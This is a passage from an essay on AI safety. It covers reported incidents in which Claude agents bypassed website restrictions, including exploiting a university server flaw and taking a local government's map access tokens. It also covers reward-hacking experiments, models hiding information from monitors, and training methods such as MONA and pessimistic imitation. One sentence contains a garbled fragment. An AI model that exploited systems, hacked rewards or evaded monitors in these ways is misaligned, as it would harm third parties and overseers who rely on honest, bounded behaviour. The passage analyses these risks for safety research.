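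The last row comes from a search that Anthropic ran after its own incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the size of the search. Automated filters picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. The search didn't include the AISI case. Most of the 481 million transcripts presumably gave the model neither an impossible task nor a way to reach a stranger's computer, so the rate of one incident in 120 million doesn't show how often incidents occur when a model has both. The 83 percent figure doesn't show the rate in ordinary use either, because those replays started at a point that few conversations reach.

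Milder workarounds are more common. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed further cases in which Claude had got around restrictions on real websites when it couldn't otherwise finish a task. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one in which a university's analysis tool returned an error. The model found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run its own commands there and complete the calculation. In another, a model took access tokens from a local government's online map and used them to get data that normally costs money. The workaround on the university's server did the task, unlike an exploit such as "{", but it used access that nobody had given the model.

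Training may have encouraged models to bypass safeguards. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing or repairing training environments that rewarded models for working around restrictions on their tools. If selection favored workarounds, the workaround rates in these incidents could be well above the model's rates before reinforcement learning, but no one has published that comparison.

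### From workarounds to takeovers

A takeover faces much more resistance than a workaround. An exploit needs only a flaw in a judge, and the university workaround needed only one badly written script. Seizing a country's mines would take many successful steps against people who notice and fight back. Even the attack on the software project failed because one maintainer was careful. Exploits and workarounds can therefore be common even if takeovers very rarely succeed, and enrichment depends on the success rate.

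Reinforcement learning also needs successes to reinforce. Models learned the planted exploits after hundreds of rewards, but a model trained in a sandbox is never rewarded for a successful takeover. Training could still make takeover plans more likely indirectly, if bad habits spread to other behavior as they did in the reward-hacking experiments. The exposure calculation doesn't include this indirect effect.

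Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) concludes that the models in Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents also seemed to stay focused on their tests and not on goals of their own. One of them scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, then stopped when it identified the system as unrelated to the exercise. In the cases it disclosed in July, Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to copy itself elsewhere or deliberately escape its test environment. AISI found that no agent in its test tried to break out of the sandbox. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models and found no confirmed case of sabotage of safety research. In a later round, however, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6, and warned that models may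 behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

The absence of independent goals is only partly comforting, because Bensinger's argument doesn't require them and the July agents behaved roughly as it predicts. Faced with a hard task, some of them tried to get access to other people's systems. The incidents aren't evidence that this worked better than solving the challenge, since the most serious attempts failed.

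For trained agents, these experiments weaken the anchoring argument's premise that dangerous outputs are very rare before selection. On one challenge, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about one in five runs. At that rate, even choosing the better of two runs could nearly double the risk. These agents had extensive training, so a model that only predicts human writing might do better or worse.

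If h rises with difficulty for serious misconduct, as it does for cheating at games, the increase multiplies the effect of enrichment. Suppose a harder goal raises the success rate of takeovers a thousandfold relative to that of ordinary plans. If the model also proposes takeovers a hundred times more often because ordinary plans look hopeless, the odds of a takeover among the successes rise by a factor of 100,000. To test this, researchers would have to give the same agents a task at several levels of difficulty, in a simulation where they can seize resources, and count how often each kind of plan appears and how often it works.

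## Features that separate useful from dangerous outputs when probability does not

The inseparability claim is about a developer whose only protection is a limit on how far selection moves from the prior. Developers also choose the task, what else to measure about an output, and what to reward. In the hospital example, a rule against seeking new access removed the takeover and kept the equally high-scoring scheduling method. It would have worked as well if the two outputs had been equally probable.

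### Proofs gain nothing from power

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a five-page paper, credited to an internal research version of Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. A bounded linear operator on such a space is a rule for moving its points that never stretches anything by more than a fixed factor. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every such operator maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, apart from trivial cases. Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace, and the proof passed a computer check, as Antipov (2026) reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*.

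Nobody knows how probable this proof would be under a model of human writing, but people had failed to write it for decades, so the probability must be tiny. Suppose u were one in a trillion and h one in a million. Selection would need a multiplier of about a trillion to return the proof reliably, and a cap that loose would give no guarantee about dangerous outputs.

The actual risk could still be small. A proof is valid if each line follows from earlier ones, and having more resources doesn't change whether it is, so there is no reason to expect harmful texts to be more common among valid proofs than among the model's other attempts. Enrichment is then about 1 or less, and the risk stays at about one in a million however rare the proof is. The fourth premise of the inseparability claim, that dangerous outputs are at least about as common as useful ones among the outputs that selection favors,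 fails for this kind of task.

The Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, provides another example besides the invariant subspace proof. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an AI model resolved it on a Sunday afternoon in July 2026 and that verification was complete by the next morning. A counterexample to this conjecture is a list of polynomials. Anyone can check it with algebra by confirming that the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere and that two different inputs give the same output.

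Even a proof can contain an exploit. In Lean, the language of the formal version of Claude's proof, an author can leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry", assume a convenient axiom, or prove an easier statement than the one people wanted. Here, the easier statement could have been about Banach spaces, a broader class that includes Hilbert spaces and for which mathematicians already had counterexamples. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) looked for all of these exploits. The auditors rebuilt the proof, found no placeholders and only Lean's three standard axioms, and confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces. They also ran the proof through three separate checkers, so a bug in one checker wouldn't have been enough to let a flawed proof pass.

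A few theorems would be dangerous in themselves. For example, a fast method for factoring large numbers would break much of the encryption in use. But that danger comes from the question the developer asked, so the developer can see it in advance.

### The search for a proof may still need resources

Power can help an agent find a proof, even if it can't improve the proof itself, because more computing power allows more attempts. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude wrote 31 million tokens over two sessions to find a new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function. If an agent finds a proof 1 percent of the time with the computing power it was given, an agent that seizes a hundred times as much might find one about 63 percent of the time. The enrichment of seizing computers would then be about 63.

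Access can also help separate useful outputs from dangerous ones. An agent that is stuck could break into another researcher's files or tamper with the proof checker. Rogero (2026) concludes from recent evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when something blocks an easier path. The agent that ran its own commands on a university's server was only trying to finish a calculation.

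Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the developer selects. If a model without tools writes a thousand proofs and a checker picks the valid ones, a proof can't acquire anything, and the developer decides how much computing power to use. If the developer instead selects among whole runs of an agent with internet access, each run includes everything the agent did on the way to the proof, and runs in which the agent acquired more may well succeed more often. The zeta function result came from Claude Code, an agent, so giving up agents altogether would probably mean losing some discoveries. Developers would lose fewer by running the agent on a closed network with a fixed budget, but this safeguard only works if the agent can't get out.

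Most valuable plans, unlike proofs, have to work in the world. A bridge design has to withstand wind and gravity, but a plan to open a battery factory also has to get past competitors, regulators and investors, all of whom can be deceived or coerced. The danger of a task therefore seems to depend more on whether its obstacles are facts or people than on how hard it is. A developer could avoid much of the danger by asking a model for the battery's chemistry, testing the result in a laboratory, and leaving the negotiations to people. That wouldn't help someone who wants superhuman negotiation.

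### One generator and two signs

A second score might separate useful outputs from dangerous ones when the task doesn't. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes a drug-discovery study that turned a thought experiment about optimizing for harm into a computational demonstration. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design, the researchers reversed one part of the scoring in a generative model that normally designs medicines, so that it rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within hours, the model generated a large number of candidate toxic molecules.

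Both uses relied on the same generator, so useful and toxic molecules must have shared a region of its distribution. Distance from the prior can't distinguish the two uses. Suppose a developer ranks a generator's molecules by predicted toxicity, then samples from the least toxic 1 percent to find medicines or the most toxic 1 percent to find poisons. Either choice moves the distribution log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the prior and makes no molecule more than 100 times as likely.

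The separation was only as accurate as the toxicity prediction. Nobody made or tested the molecules, so the study shows how easily someone can redirect such a search but provides little evidence of how toxic the molecules were. Anyone who can measure a danger well enough to avoid it can also misuse that measurement to search for it.

Power is harder to predict than toxicity, because a similar score for the battery plans would have to predict who could still refuse or reverse each step, and no one can reliably measure that. Human behavior may contain some of the missing information. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023) note in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* that people become much more careful when a catastrophe is possible. They tested this in a small grid world with a cliff along one edge, where a player could give up some reward to move more reliably.

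Given 10,000 demonstrations without information about care, a standard method for inferring rewards identified the cliff as bad but greatly underestimated how bad. With information about care, 100 computer-generated demonstrations were enough to infer how severe a fall was. Ten games played by one author were also enough, though with much more variation elsewhere on the map. So a record of how carefully people act can reveal a danger that the frequency of their actions doesn't. However, people are careful only about dangers they recognise, and the experiment is very small.

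### Rewarding steps that an overseer can follow

Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward an early action for what happens much later. Suppose an agent running the battery project does a safety inspector a favor in March, and in June the same inspector overlooks a failed test. If the factory opens on time, training reinforces the favor, even though nobody who read about it in March saw anything wrong.

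Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that breaks this connection. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods train each action to maximize different things:

ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval now

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help in the long run, made without seeing its results. The agent can still learn long plans, because the overseer approves of steps toward them. But if the agent does someone a favor in March, the outcome in June adds nothing to the reward for it, so training reinforces the favor only if the overseer already thought it was a good idea.

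Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which an exploit needs at least two steps and no single step is enough. In their first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA and the same feedback, it earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

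In the second experiment, the model reviewed loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten version, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that hid the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions were better than they could have been without nationality. The MONA model did about as well as possible without that information, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its performance.

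The third experiment used a grid world in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the original study's released data. An agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5 percent of the time and did the intended task 7.7 percent. With MONA, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9 percent of the time.

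In that comparison, the overseer's approval was exact. Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples, using one classifier for intended behavior and another for cheating. The best agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and ran most versions only once. An agent that fails this often has little opportunity to cheat, so this result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

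Approval also has to stay independent of outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The hidden signal came back because the fixed copy responded to the tone, even though no one intended it to. A prediction market could fail similarly if traders noticed the signal and bet that the application would score well.

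MONA lowers the enrichment of dangerous plans by withholding the reward for their distant results, but it doesn't lower h. If a model already tends to deceive inspectors, MONA doesn't remove the tendency. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a bad step look good. MONA does nothing specific to prevent a harmful act that takes only one step, so the steps must be small enough for an overseer to judge.

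MONA can make an agent less useful. Farquhar and colleagues say an agent trained with it would find a move like AlphaGo's move 37 difficult or impossible to learn, because experts didn't foresee the move's value. This partly supports the inseparability claim, since some excellent strategies are as hard to understand as some dangerous ones. But people can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had, so the agent can still learn to do better than its overseer on the steps the overseer understands. MONA also isn't needed for Go or formal proofs, where the score measures exactly what people want. It is more useful in cases like the battery factory, where people may not be able to tell from an excellent result how the agent got it.

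### An imitator that asks for help

The pessimistic imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) changes the prior instead of the score. It takes the minimum of the predictions made by its hypotheses about people, whereas an ordinary Bayesian imitator averages them.

1. The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates, by how much weight the evidence gives them.
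2. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
4. Since these minimums usually add up to less than 1, it uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the imitator keeps three models with equal weight.

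| | Sign a contract | Wait | Break into a competitor's computers | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | 0% | |
| Model C | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Average | 60% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

If a score ranks the break-in first, picking the highest-scoring of 50 samples from the averaged model selects it about 97 percent of the time. The pessimistic imitator never proposes it, because it uses the lowest probability that any plausible model gives an action, and two of them give the break-in zero. Taking the minimum also handles the twin hypotheses that switch to maximizing reward after some new event. Adding such a twin raises the average probability of the maximizing behavior but can't raise the minimum.

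The guarantee assumes that the true model of the demonstrator is among the candidates. If its initial weight is w, the probability that it stays among the candidates the imitator keeps is at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, this lower bound is 99.9 percent. As long as the imitator keeps the true model, it never makes an action more likely than the demonstrator would.

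Cohen and colleagues use a pessimistic imitator to fix the KL penalty. A policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within 10 nats of the trusted people, which isn't true of an ordinary imitator. If those people never do something, no policy with a finite KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator will do it either.

Whether people ever take each step of a plan can separate useful superhuman plans from dangerous ones, even when both are very rare. Suppose a project has twenty decisions, and people choose the best option half the time at each one. The probability of getting all twenty right is about one in a million, and the result may be better than anything a person has done. A model that always produces this plan has a KL divergence of about 14 nats from the human distribution, so a KL limit of 14 nats allows it, but no finite limit allows a step that people never take.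 The separation is imperfect because some people do break into computers, and a series of ordinary purchases can add up to a monopoly.

Pessimism also makes good plans less likely. If disagreement among the models lowers the probability of each good decision from 50 to 40 percent, the probability of making twenty good decisions in a row falls from about one in a million to one in 91 million. Cohen and colleagues aim for performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic, and accept that their method may rule out the best possible performance. Asking a person for help doesn't fully solve this, because the helper may be no better at a superhuman task than the models of that person.

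Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become less frequent over time, in the sense that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite expected sum. Their bound on this sum is the number of possible actions × (24/w + 12)/α³. With ten actions and the values of w and α above, the bound is about 2 × 10^35, so the imitator could ask at every step for longer than any project will last without exceeding it.

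In a toy example, the imitator did much better than the bound requires. It had about half a million models of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations no longer fit. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the travel agent for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Clients needed recommendations in about three-eighths of the steps, so the travel agent handled about 4 percent of the requests.

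No one can run the method on a language model yet. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe could occur, since the models might all miss the same possibility. An exact zero is also hard to get from models that give every token some probability.

### A filter that catches 99 percent

A developer who can't use either method can still filter outputs before selection. A filter that removes 99 percent of dangerous outputs and keeps all the useful ones cuts the ratio h/u a hundredfold. If h and u both start at one in a million, the worst case for a quantilizer with q equal to u falls from 100 percent to 1 percent. In this example, the filter makes the inseparability claim false, even though useful outputs are as rare as before.

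If the filter also discards 90 percent of useful outputs, perhaps because superhuman plans look strange, the ratio of dangerous to useful outputs falls only tenfold. Even a hundredfold reduction in harmful outputs may not be enough for a heavily used model. In an example from Angell and colleagues, a model that answers a million queries a day produces about one harmful output a day. The filter would reduce that to about one every hundred days.

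The hundredfold figure also assumes that the dangerous outputs the filter misses are no more successful than those it catches, but selection can favor the missed ones. The next table shows how much the filter reduces the share of successful outputs that are dangerous, assuming that this share starts small.

| Success rate of missed dangerous outputs, compared with caught ones | Reduction in the dangerous share of successes |
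|---|---|
| A tenth as high | 991-fold |
| The same | 100-fold |
| 10 times as high | 11-fold |
| 100 times as high | 2-fold |
| 1,000 times as high | 1.1-fold |

If the missed outputs succeed k times as often as the caught ones, the reduction is a factor of 1 + 99/k. One reason to expect k to be above 1 is that a plan that hides its fraud well enough to get past a filter may also get past investors and inspectors. But a plan that devotes half its steps to concealment might fail at the actual task.

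Each round of training can make the problem worse. If every round doubles the frequency of the dangerous outputs that the filter misses, seven rounds make them 128 times as common, which more than cancels the hundredfold reduction. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to selecting for antibiotic-resistant bacteria. They imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious emails. A scanner would catch its code at first, but if the scanner's result is part of the reward, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner doesn't detect it.

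A developer can check whether harmful outputs are getting past the filter by keeping a second detector out of the selection process. The filter is missing them if stronger selection makes its alarms rarer but the second detector finds as much harm as before. The loan experiment had this pattern. After ordinary training, the monitor gave almost no penalties, but changing an applicant's nationality greatly reduced the model's performance, so the decisions still depended on nationality.

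A more direct test is to measure what share of dangerous outputs the filter catches as the number of draws rises. Suppose independent experts examine the best of 1, 100 and 10,000 draws for many tasks, and find that the filter caught 99, 90 and 50 percent of the dangerous ones. That would mean dangerous outputs the filter misses are more likely to be the best of many draws than those it catches. Dangerous outputs may be too rare for ordinary sampling to find enough of them. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20. But this works only if the unsafe version produces the same kinds of hidden harm as the original and the judges recognise harm that the filter misses.

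Neither test shows whether the filter taught the model to evade it. Testing that would require training one copy of a model with the filter in its reward and another without it, then comparing how much harm gets past the filter. Farquhar and colleagues once did something like this by accident, when they reversed the sign of the monitor's reward in the loan experiment and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still avoided mentioning nationality and hid it in the tone, probably because it had seldom mentioned nationality before training. The monitor checked for an output that was already rare, and training led the model to one that the monitor couldn't detect, so the monitor hadn't taught the model to hide anything.
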